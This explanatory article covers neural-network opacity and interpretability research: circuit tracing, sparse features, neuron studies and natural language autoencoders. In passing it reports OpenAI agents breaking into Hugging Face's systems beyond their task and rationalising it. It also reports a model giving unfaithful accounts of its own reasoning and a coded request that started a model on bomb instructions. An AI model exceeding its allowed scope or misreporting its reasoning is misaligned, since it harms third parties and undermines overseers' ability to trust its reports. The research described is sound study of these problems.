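# Why AI models are called black boxes and whether their builders can explain how they reach decisions

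## What makes a neural network a black box

A black box is a system that people know only by its inputs and outputs. With practice they can predict the outputs from the inputs, but they can't see the workings in between. Engineers adopted the term during radar research in the Second World War. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby devoted a chapter of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) to the idea. He imagined a sealed device from an alien source. An experimenter flips its switches, notes what each one does to the sound or the dials, and learns to predict the device's behavior without knowing what is inside.

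In artificial intelligence (AI), "black box" usually refers to neural networks, which are programs made of many simple arithmetic units whose connection strengths come from training rather than from a programmer. The chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on neural networks, as do many programs that tutor schoolchildren or score their essays. The companies that build these networks can read every number inside them, so the networks are not sealed to them in Ashby's sense, but the companies often cannot say why a model gave one answer rather than another.

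Several things can hide a system's workings, and people who argue about black boxes often mean different ones. Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the Machine 'Thinks'* distinguishes three. The first is secrecy, when a company or government agency keeps its system private to hold off competitors or stop people from gaming it. The second is the reader's lack of expertise, since publishing a program doesn't help someone who can't read code. The third is the scale and form of the computation. Burrell's example was a small network that reads handwritten digits. A person would describe digits by their loops, bars and diagonals, but the patterns inside the network did not match those features.

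The remedies differ too. Disclosure or an outside audit can address secrecy, and teaching can address a lack of expertise, but these remedies don't help much with scale and form. Scale and form are also the only one of Burrell's obstacles that affects the builders, who have all the files and know how to read them.

### From weights to answers

A single unit, or neuron, takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as turning any negative total into zero. The resulting number is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the activations of the layer before it. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while the activations are recalculated for every input.

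A language model is a large network of this sort that predicts text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Software cuts the user's question into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. The numbers pass through the layers, and the network produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a high-scoring token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again for the next one.

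Training sets the weights. They start out random, so the first predictions are useless. The training program takes a passage of real text, compares the network's prediction with the token that comes next, and works out whether a slightly higher or lower value for each weight would have made the error smaller. It shifts every weight a little in the better direction and moves on to the next passage. Later rounds apply the same kind of correction to sample conversations and graded answers, which turns the text predictor into an assistant.

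A network small enough to work by hand shows what comes out of this. Network A has two inputs, x1 and x2, each of them 0 or 1 (off or on), two neurons in the middle and one output:

```
h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)
output = h1 − 2·h2
```

The expression "max(0, …)" keeps a positive number as it is and replaces a negative one with 0. So h1 counts the inputs that are on, and h2 stays at 0 unless both are on. With one input on, the output is 1. With both on, h1 is 2 and h2 is 1, so the output is 2 − 2 = 0. The network therefore computes whether exactly one input is on.

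If training has got every number right except the −2, which is still −1.5, then with both inputs on, the output is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 instead of 0. A lower weight would have given a smaller error, so the training program lowers it. The change is usually proportional to the slope of the squared error, which here is 2 × 0.5 = 1. With a step size of 0.1, the weight moves to −1.6. The next output is 0.4, the next correction takes the weight to −1.68, and each further correction removes a fifth of the remaining error. After twenty corrections the weight is about −1.994. A person wrote the correction procedure and supplied the examples, but nobody typed in −2 or wrote down "subtract twice the overlap". An onlooker reads that rule into the finished numbers afterwards.

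Programmers specify what ordinary software does. If a food-delivery app lets a customer tip the driver, that is because a person programmed it to, as Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, points out in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He compares training a neural network to growing a plant, where the gardener chooses the species and puts up a trellis but cannot predict the exact shape. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes training similarly: "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge."

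Not all machine learning models are black boxes. In the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note that much early work on explaining models used small ones designed to be interpretable. In a decision tree, for example, a person can follow the branches that led to a decision, and that path explains it. The large neural networks behind today's chatbots have no such path to follow.

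### Two networks with the same answers

Network B takes the same two inputs and also has two neurons in the middle:

```
h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)
output = h1 + h2
```

With inputs of 0 or 1 there are only four cases, so it is possible to test both networks completely.

| x1 | x2 | A: h1 | A: h2 | A: output | B: h1 | B: h2 | B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
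| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two networks' outputs match in every row of the table, but the values of their middle neurons do not. Network A counts the inputs that are on and subtracts the excess if two are on. In Network B, one middle neuron checks whether the first input exceeds the second, the other checks the reverse, and the output is their sum. Someone who sees only the outputs cannot tell which network produced them, even after trying every input. The mathematician Claude Shannon showed more generally that, in electrical networks, indefinitely many internal structures can produce any given pattern of outward behaviour.

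The difference matters because the two networks agree only on the inputs in the table. Given 0.5 and 0.5, Network A outputs 1 while Network B outputs 0. No one can test a real model on every possible input, and its answers on untested inputs depend on which method training happened to find. Sharkey and colleagues cite image-recognition research in which networks identified elephants more by the texture of their hide than by their shape, and fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Such a fish detector can do very well on holiday snapshots but may fail on underwater photos, where no one is holding the fish.

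Looking inside the small networks does show how they differ. If h2 is forced to 0, Network A goes wrong only when both inputs are on, where it outputs 2. Network B goes wrong only when the second input alone is on, where it outputs 0. Researchers who study large models run the same basic experiment by changing something inside the model and seeing which answers change.

### The size of a real model

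Network A uses seven numbers, counting the 1s that the formulas leave unwritten. According to its model card, *Kimi K3*, a language model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 93 layers and 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly all of them weights. Each token passes through only 104 billion parameters, because the design sends different tokens to different parts of the network. A person reading one number per second would need about 89,000 years to read the whole model, and about 3,300 years to read the part that handles a single token. Such numbers are set by training on text, and the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 15.5 trillion training tokens for the company's earlier, smaller model.

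Kimi K3 is a useful case because secrecy does little to prevent people from studying it. Moonshot released the full weights for anyone to download in July 2026, along with a detailed technical report, according to Lv (2026) in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. A skilled engineer with a copy faces neither of the first two obstacles on Burrell's list, but still has to make sense of 2.8 trillion unlabeled numbers.

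A long list can be readable if each entry means something on its own, as in a telephone directory. Researchers use the word "feature" for a pattern of activations that stands for something a person can name. In the simplest case, which they hoped to find, each feature would have its own neuron, with one for "Texas" and another for "ends in 5". Early studies found some neurons like that, but many did not match a single feature. The most famous of these, in an image model, responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

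The standard explanation is superposition, in which concepts share neurons because a network has more concepts to represent than neurons. For example, the activations of two neurons can be plotted as a position on a sheet of paper, with three concepts represented by evenly spaced arrows from the centre to (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron takes part in all three concepts and the second in two, so neither stands for a single concept. A later layer can still tell which concept is present by checking which arrow the position lies along. This gradually becomes less reliable as concepts appear together: with two present, each registers at half strength. Since most concepts are absent from most sentences, the network gains more from sharing neurons than it loses.

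Amodei writes that when Anthropic's researchers studied language models, the vast majority of neurons seemed to represent a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. The researchers then used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to find combinations of neurons, known as features, that had clearer meanings. They found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and Amodei thinks even a small model may have a billion or more.

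### Four kinds of account

The question of why a model produced a particular output has four kinds of answer, and much confusion comes from giving one kind to a person who asked for another. Suppose a model scores a child's essay 3 out of 6, and a parent asks why.

| Kind of account | Question it answers | In the case of the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic explanation | What computation inside the network produced this output? | Which features were active on this essay, and how they pushed up the score for the token "3" |
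| Historical explanation | What did the builders give the model that made such an output likely? | The marked essays, rewards and instructions behind the model |
| Stated reason | What does the model write when someone asks why, or while working towards the answer? | "The argument needs more evidence" |
| Behavioural test | How does the output change when the input changes? | Whether the mark goes up after someone corrects only the spelling |

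The model's stated reason is the easiest explanation to get and the one a parent will usually see. But it is more text from the same network, and it may not match the process that produced the mark. Researchers call the reason faithful if it matches. AI companies are concerned about unfaithful reasons. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind on the search for "discrepancies between a model's communicated reasoning and its internal state."

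Stated reasons can still be very informative. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents given a coding test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Axios reports that investigators later read one agent's written reasoning, in which it noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then justified continuing by saying that the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. OpenAI's researchers find that written reasoning is currently useful for spotting things like deception, but they call full reliance on it brittle.

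A behavioural test needs no access to the model's internals, so a school can run one on a product whose maker reveals nothing. If correcting the spelling raises the mark from 3 to 5, then spelling affects the mark, even if the model explains the mark in terms of evidence and argument. But as the two small networks show, a test covers only the inputs that somebody tried. Amodei adds that testing for deceit is difficult because the model's outward behaviour cannot be trusted. He compares the method to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them.

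A model's training history explains its general tendencies better than its individual answers. The account of how a weight moved from −1.5 to −2 is complete because it involves only one weight and one mistake. With trillions of weights and trillions of tokens, builders can often say what sort of training pushed a model towards flattery or short answers, but they can seldom say why it gave a particular essay a 3. The history also doesn't determine the mechanism, since the same four examples could produce a network like A or one like B, depending on the random starting weights.

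Only a mechanistic explanation would distinguish A from B on the four inputs in the table. It is also the hardest kind to get, and researchers want it for different purposes. Sharkey and colleagues separate the question "why did my model make this decision?" from the question of how a model solves a whole class of problems, and they use the word "mechanistic" only for work on the second question. The parent with the essay is asking about one decision. Much laboratory work is about classes of problems, so even correct results may not answer the parent's question.

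### What builders admit

The companies that sell these models have openly said how little they understand them. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told Fortune (2021) that "we don't understand how these neural networks work" and that this makes their errors hard to reason about. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that models develop their own strategies during training, that these strategies "arrive inscrutable to us", and that the company does not understand how models do most of the things they do. The front page of Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where its interpretability researchers publish, says of these models that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

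Sharkey and colleagues, who include academics and staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, write that developers do not need to understand the mechanisms a model learns and almost never do. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as quoted by Computer Weekly, describes the behaviour of general-purpose models as "often difficult to predict, even for developers". Axios found that by September 2026 every leading AI company had a team whose job was to work out what its own models were doing.

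Developers' admissions that they don't fully understand their models seem safe to take at face value. Amodei's essay calls for more interpretability research and openly says that Anthropic hopes to gain a commercial advantage from it, which gives the company some reason to stress the need. But Anthropic also sells the models, and customers would rather hear that the maker understands the product. OpenAI makes much the same admission, and so do academics with nothing to sell.

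Amodei claims only that nobody knows why a model makes its choices "at a specific or precise level". Builders know the network's layout, the broad type of data that went in, the training procedure and the exact arithmetic. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, who work on interpretability at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire, compare the position to biology, where the mechanisms also emerged without anyone programming them. Biologists know a great deal about animals even though they have no blueprint for them.

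Amodei also calls this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology, which is probably too strong. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane worked out, in 1971, how it acts on the body. Neural networks may be new in that engineers built them and can inspect every part of them, yet still cannot explain them.

### Whether the term still fits

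Some researchers think that "black box" is now misleading, and on Ashby's definition they have a point. The experimenter with the alien device could only flip switches and watch, whereas a researcher with a neural network can record every activation, silence any neuron and rerun the same input a thousand times, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. Engineers have long used the term "grey box" for systems whose structure is partly known, and it describes neural networks better.

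Researchers have also followed some computations from end to end. OpenAI's researchers trained small language models in which they forced most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few dozen connections instead of thousands. They then pruned the network to the smallest part that could still do a simple Python task, closing a piece of text with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. One neuron in that part detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double. A later step finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end. This small circuit works with the rest of the network removed, and deleting its few connections makes the model fail. This is about as good as a mechanistic explanation gets, but the models were far smaller than commercial ones, and large parts of even these remain unexplained.

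The results on commercial models are partial. Anthropic's researchers have traced parts of the computation in one of the company's models using a method called circuit tracing. They say the method captures only a fraction of what the model does on a short prompt, and that a person needs a few hours to make sense of the result.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by Nick Cammarata in autumn 2026, makes a bolder objection, challenging superposition itself. It argues that the field misread its own founding examples. Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, helped find some of them, including the circuit that first introduced superposition. In a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, which treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. On this view, much of what had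 looked like random sharing was a neuron expanding to cover related meanings. For example, one neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then also detected "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what one counts as a single job. Other work supports the hypothesis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that plain neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as the features from sparse autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues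 (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given only a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues, who include Cammarata, acknowledge that some neurons are mixtures.

If these results hold up, individual neurons are far easier to interpret than most of the field believed a year earlier, but there are still a great many of them to interpret. Tigges and colleagues had found that switching off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in the part of the model they studied raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) took that same 2.9% as a limit and measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token. Within every family of conventional models, the larger ones needed a smaller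 share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

That figure counts the neurons the model needs to keep its predictions nearly intact on text in general. Far fewer may have determined one particular answer, so the figure doesn't measure how long an explanation of that answer must be. But it does mean that understanding individual neurons isn't enough to explain a decision. A person or program must also find the neurons that mattered, describe how they combined, and test that description by changing them.

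These neuron studies also used models with public weights. The blogger testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, finds the work convincing but notes that outsiders have no idea whether the techniques carry over to company models with unpublished designs, though some of it probably does. For an engineer at the company that trained the model, "black box" overstates how hidden its workings are. But the old definition fits almost exactly for a parent or teacher using a commercial tutoring program, who has no access to the weights and no training in how to read them.

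## How Claude adds 36 and 59 and how it says it does

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, correctly adds 36 and 59 to get 95. When asked how, it describes the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced part of the computation and found a different method. Their study partly explains the mechanisms behind single answers from a model that the public was using at the time.

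### A more readable copy of the model

The researchers call their method circuit tracing. In 2025 they shared the common view that superposition makes individual neurons too jumbled to read, so they built a copy of the model that replaces the neurons with more readable parts.

The idea behind the copy comes from the sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts the activations at one point in the model into a much larger set of features and is trained to reproduce the original activations from them. Training penalises both errors in the reproduction and activity among the features. The penalty on activity pushes most features to zero on any given piece of text, which is why researchers call them sparse. A feature that is active almost only on passages about Texas is easy to label.

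In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a relative of the autoencoder called a transcoder, which takes the input to a layer of neurons and approximates the layer's output. In their version, a feature can also feed directly into every later layer, which shortens the chains of cause and effect. Their copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, and the researchers labelled the ones they needed by reading passages that activated them.

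On its own, the copy isn't very accurate. Ameisen and colleagues tested copies of a small 18-layer model on tokens that the model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, and the best copy predicted the same token as the original half the time. So for each prompt they study, the researchers add correction terms that make up the difference between the copy and the original. The corrected copy then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, but nobody can say what the corrections mean. The researchers also take the attention pattern, which controls how information moves between words, from the original model and hold it fixed.

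They can then calculate how much each feature contributed to the next one by multiplying its activation by the weight of the connection. In Network A, the small network that checks whether exactly one input is on, when both inputs are on, h1 contributes 2 × 1 = 2 to the output and h2 contributes 1 × (−2) = −2, so they cancel out.

An attribution graph is a diagram that traces these contributions from the words of the prompt to one output token. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program removes the least important parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and other nodes, and the graph explains about a fifth less of the behaviour. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain, and a person groups features with similar meanings by hand.

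Because the graph describes the copy, it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers suppress or boost a group of features in the real model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring these effects, so they couldn't adjust them afterwards to fit the results.

### From Dallas to Austin

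Their introductory example was the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". A person would probably reach that answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. A language model might instead have memorised a similar sentence from its training text, and the output would look the same.

The graph contained both kinds of route. In one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The other was a parallel shortcut that skipped the Texas step.

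When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the real model, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. The features that promote naming a capital barely changed. When the researchers suppressed those instead, the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

In the most telling test, the researchers ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. They then ran the Dallas sentence again, suppressing the Texas features and activating the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still contained "Dallas". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin cannot explain that answer, so the model must have been able to use the state as an intermediate step. Swapping in features for places other than US states also worked, but the researchers had to activate those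 features more strongly.

### Two paths to 95

To see what the addition features did, the researchers gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature. Some features depended on the approximate size of the numbers and others on their last digits. On 36 + 59, these features formed two parallel paths.

| Path | Early feature | Middle feature | Result |
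|---|---|---|---|
| Rough size | Add something near 57 | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | Add something ending in 9 | Something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

The labels and the estimate of 92 are approximate, but the estimate only has to fall between 90 and 100, because 95 is the nearest number ending in 5 to anything in that range.

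When people add 36 and 59 on paper, they add the tens digits to get 8, then add the carried 1 to get 9. In Claude's traced computation, the 9 comes from the estimate of the whole sum. The last digit comes from something like a memorised table of one-digit sums, which many people also use.

The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in text that wasn't written as arithmetic. One example was a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes, so the next number should be 45. Another was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volumes are numbered from a base year of 1959, so volume 36 dates from 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model gave the year as 1998 instead of 1995. Since 9 + 9 ends in 8, this is good evidence that the model uses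 such features to add and that their labels are about right.

Lindsey and colleagues cite two studies of other models that also describe methods of arithmetic unlike carrying. Nikankin and colleagues had earlier concluded that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many small rules implemented by particular neurons, instead of one coherent procedure. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a more orderly mechanism in which the model represents numbers as points on a helix.

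The researchers then asked Claude in a chat to answer 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, it replied, "I added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, then added the tens". They also traced how the model produced 95 in this conversation, in case it added differently when chatting, and found the same features as before.

Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to add and to explain addition as separate skills. It learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, and people who explain 36 + 59 usually describe carrying. It learned to produce sums directly, with no text to show how a neural network might do it. Claude could predict the next token of a textbook explanation whether or not the explanation matched its own computation, so this training did not make the two match. Claude's explanation is therefore a confabulation, a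 plausible but false account given without intent to deceive.

Tracing misses part of the computation, so it cannot rule out that something like carrying happened somewhere in the model. But the two paths are enough to give the answer, and the model's explanation included neither.

### A correct lesson and a false report

Claude's reply gives a correct method for adding 36 and 59. The steps produce 95, and they work for whole numbers of any length. But the reply is false as an account of how Claude added the two numbers.

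For a child learning to add, the quality of the lesson matters more than how the teacher gets the answer. A teacher may work out 36 + 59 by adding 60 and taking away 1, then show the class how to carry, and the lesson is no worse for it. An accurate description of Claude's method would make a poor lesson for a beginner, who would have to estimate the sum to within about 5 before using the last digit to find the exact answer. Parents and teachers can check Claude's lesson against ordinary arithmetic without knowing anything about neural networks.

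Claude's account of how it adds matters when someone uses it to predict what the model will do next. Carrying repeats one simple step, so a person who believed the account might expect Claude to add two 12-digit numbers as reliably as two 2-digit ones. The paths the researchers traced don't support that expectation, because an estimate good enough to choose between 85 and 95 does little to determine the middle digits of a much longer sum.

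A model's wrong account of its own reasoning also matters when it grades a child's work. If a model marks an essay down for spelling but writes that the argument needs more evidence, a child who follows the advice may get the same mark again. The advice may still be good, and a teacher can check that by reading the essay, but a parent who challenges the mark needs to know what produced it.

A good explanation is therefore only weak evidence that the model reached its answer that way. Claude described carrying correctly, but researchers had to experiment on the model's internals to find out that it hadn't used that method.

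### Why the model invented an answer

Lindsey and colleagues used the same method to study hallucination, in which a model makes up facts. When they asked Claude which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could find no record of such a sports figure. Without the formatting that marks a conversation with an assistant, the same model continued "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". One would expect this from training on text alone, since the name of a sport nearly always comes next in such a sentence.

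In the assistant, features the researchers labelled "can't answer" promote the apology. Surprisingly, the chat format itself activates these features, so the model declines by default. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for a familiar name and a known answer suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model outputs "Basketball". When the name is unfamiliar, the "can't answer" features stay active.

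The researchers tested this by activating the "known answer" features while asking about Michael Batkin. The model then named a sport, such as chess. When they suppressed those features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave uncertain replies such as "Hypothetical". Contrary to the account, activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline to answer about Jordan.

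The circuit also helps explain an error that occurred without any tampering. The researchers asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Several "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and were holding back the "can't answer" group. When the researchers suppressed the "known answer" features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. For Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, those features were inactive and the model declined without any intervention.

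The features responded to a familiar name as though the answer were known too. That explains the guess, and the choice of paper is understandable, since Karpathy and the paper are both well known in the same field. This is awkward for a parent or teacher, because this kind of error is most likely when the subject sounds familiar. For example, a model may answer "I don't know" about an obscure author but still invent a book by a famous one.

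### What tracing leaves out

The researchers chose these examples from their successes. They estimate that their method, the most careful one published at the time, gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then its graphs explained only a small part of what the model was doing.

A trained researcher can sometimes spot the main mechanism in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one or two hours, though testing it takes longer. But each graph explains only one output token. A 100-word reply from a tutoring program contains more than 100 tokens, so tracing them all would take over 100 hours, even at one hour per token. Many of those tokens would be routine words that need no explanation, but someone would still have to choose which ones mattered.

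Because the method holds attention fixed, the graph shows what information moved from one word to another but not why the model moved it. Graphs also show only active features, so they are poor at explaining why something did not happen. In one test, a coded request led Claude to begin giving instructions for making a bomb. The graph could not show why the features that normally produce a refusal did not activate in time.

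The intervention experiments have a weakness too. To suppress a feature, Lindsey and colleagues generally pushed it to a negative multiple of its normal value, which is a stronger change than switching it off. In the hallucination experiments, they needed quite high strengths to get interesting effects. Gentler changes should have been enough if the features they had found were the whole cause, so they conclude that they had found only part of it.

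For these reasons, a successful trace is much more informative than an unsuccessful one. If the California swap produces Sacramento, the model can use the state as a step. A search that finds no bias or deception is only modestly reassuring, because the researchers think there is a very significant chance that their method would miss the computation that mattered.

### Trouble with sparse features

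Some of these limits come from faults in the features themselves, several of which Arora and colleagues list. The copy never matches the original exactly, so part of every explanation consists of correction terms that nobody can interpret. A feature for one concept can split into several narrower ones, which makes it hard to tell whether two graphs show the same mechanism. A narrow feature can also take over some of the cases that a broader one would otherwise cover. For example, a feature for words beginning with S may not activate on "short" because another feature already covers that word. The label "begins with S" then fits most examples but not all.

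Researchers may also find structure that training did not put there. Sparse autoencoders can produce tidy-looking features even from a network with random weights, and researchers often can't distinguish these from learned features using the usual summary scores. This is less of a worry for the Dallas and Karpathy results, because they rest on changes to the real model as well as on the labels.

Sparse features have also been disappointing in practice. Arora and colleagues cite studies in which methods trained on labelled examples often outperformed them. By December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team's new aim is to solve specific safety problems directly and measure progress by results.

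### Reading the neurons directly

Earlier studies often compared sparse features with a layer's output, which mixes the activations of its neurons together. To make the case for going back to neurons, Arora and colleagues used the separate activations instead, and the circuits they needed became about 100 times smaller. A better way to assign credit to each neuron closed most of the remaining gap with sparse features.

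Their main test was grammatical agreement. After "The parents", for example, a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". In the open model Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of this difference. The difference remained when the researchers set all the other neurons to their average activations, but largely disappeared when they set only those 200 to their averages.

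They then repeated the Dallas experiment on the chat version of the same model. Their program picked out 257 neurons. They chose 23 of these by hand and sorted them into six groups matching the ones Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude. The match is limited evidence because the researchers already knew what they were looking for. One of their two "Dallas" neurons, for example, responds mainly to Houston. Their interventions on the neurons gave better evidence. Adjusting any group except the one for "state" changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the "Texas" group led it to name the capitals of other states. In most of 50 similar questions, adjusting one neuron changed the answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". The two teams, using different methods on different models, found the same intermediate step.

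Cammarata argues more broadly that the field gave up on neurons too early. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started rated only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons as interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata now blames much of that pessimism on weak tools and old model designs. The older image model InceptionV1, which helped convince researchers that neurons were tangled, had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata trained a version with the same size and training data, but with design changes that other engineers had introduced to improve performance, and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. This result may not hold for chatbots, since it comes from an image model and Cammarata's figures for language models are still preliminary.

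Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, give another reason why neurons had seemed harder to interpret than they are. Researchers usually described a neuron by the text that activates it, which can miss its effect on the model's output. One neuron in Llama pushes the model towards the word "John" both on a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automated description, based on when it activates, does not mention "John".

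They also looked at how models store facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, which had been one argument against studying neurons individually. But these neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, which suggests that an explanation in terms of neurons may be readable but long.

Reading neurons directly avoids having to train a copy of the model and the errors a copy introduces, but other difficulties remain. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, though they have since built a system that automates much of the tracing and labelling. Their method also holds attention fixed when it assigns credit, so it has the same limitation as Anthropic's. These studies used open models, so they don't provide a second check on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds.

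*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had added to a model.

In December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had shifted its focus over the past year from taking whole models apart to work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Part of that work is investigating particular incidents to find out why a model acted as it did. This is closer to what a parent asks about a child's mark than the older goal of a complete account, although the team investigates cyberattacks and cover-ups rather than school marks.

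## Why Claude answered an English question in Russian

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language nobody had asked for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how researchers traced these replies to mistakes in the training data.

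The researchers had whole conversations to examine and only vague ideas about the cause, so they needed help deciding where to look. Circuit tracing would have been an awkward way to begin because it explains one chosen token at a time. Instead, they used a new tool that describes a model's activations in English.

### Turning activations into sentences

The tool is a natural language autoencoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it converts activations into another form and then rebuilds them from it, but it uses a passage of English instead of a set of features.

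It has two parts, a verbaliser and a reconstructor, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives the activations for one token at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model, and writes four or five short passages about them. The reconstructor receives only those passages and tries to rebuild the original activations.

According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the method uses this round trip because nobody knows what an activation really stands for, so nobody can directly mark a description right or wrong. But a program can measure how far the rebuilt numbers are from the originals. Training uses that error to reward the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate rebuilding, and to adjust the reconstructor's weights so that its next attempt is more accurate.

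At first the verbaliser wrote nonsense, because it had never received activations in place of a word. To give both parts a head start, the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text, asked it to guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one, and trained the two parts on these guesses.

They report the quality of the rebuilding as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

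```
FVE = 1 − (average squared rebuilding error)
          / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)
```

An FVE of 1 means the reconstructor rebuilds the activation perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than giving the average every time. Suppose an activation takes the values 1, 3, 5 and 7 on four different tokens. The mean is 4, the squared distances from it are 9, 1, 1 and 9, and their average is 5. If the verbaliser writes only "low" for the first two tokens and "high" for the others, the reconstructor's best guesses are 2 and 6. Each guess is off by 1, so the average squared error is 1 and the FVE is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

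After the head start, the real tools typically had a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.3 to 0.4. By the end of training they reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the rebuilt activations still lacked 20 to 40 percent of the variance.

The FVE can be high even when the words don't have their ordinary meaning. If the verbaliser in the example always wrote "high" for low values and "low" for high ones, the reconstructor would learn to reverse them and the FVE would still be 0.8. In early experiments without the head start, some descriptions turned into garbled text even as the FVE rose. The researchers checked the finished tools for a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor was mostly relying on the meaning of the sentences rather than their exact wording.

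### From vodka to the training data

One of the English prompts that got a Russian reply mentioned vodka, but when the researchers read the descriptions token by token, they found references to Russian before that word appeared. The descriptions repeatedly referred to the user as a non-native English speaker whose first language was "really" Russian. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne" and ran the prompt again, the model still answered in Russian.

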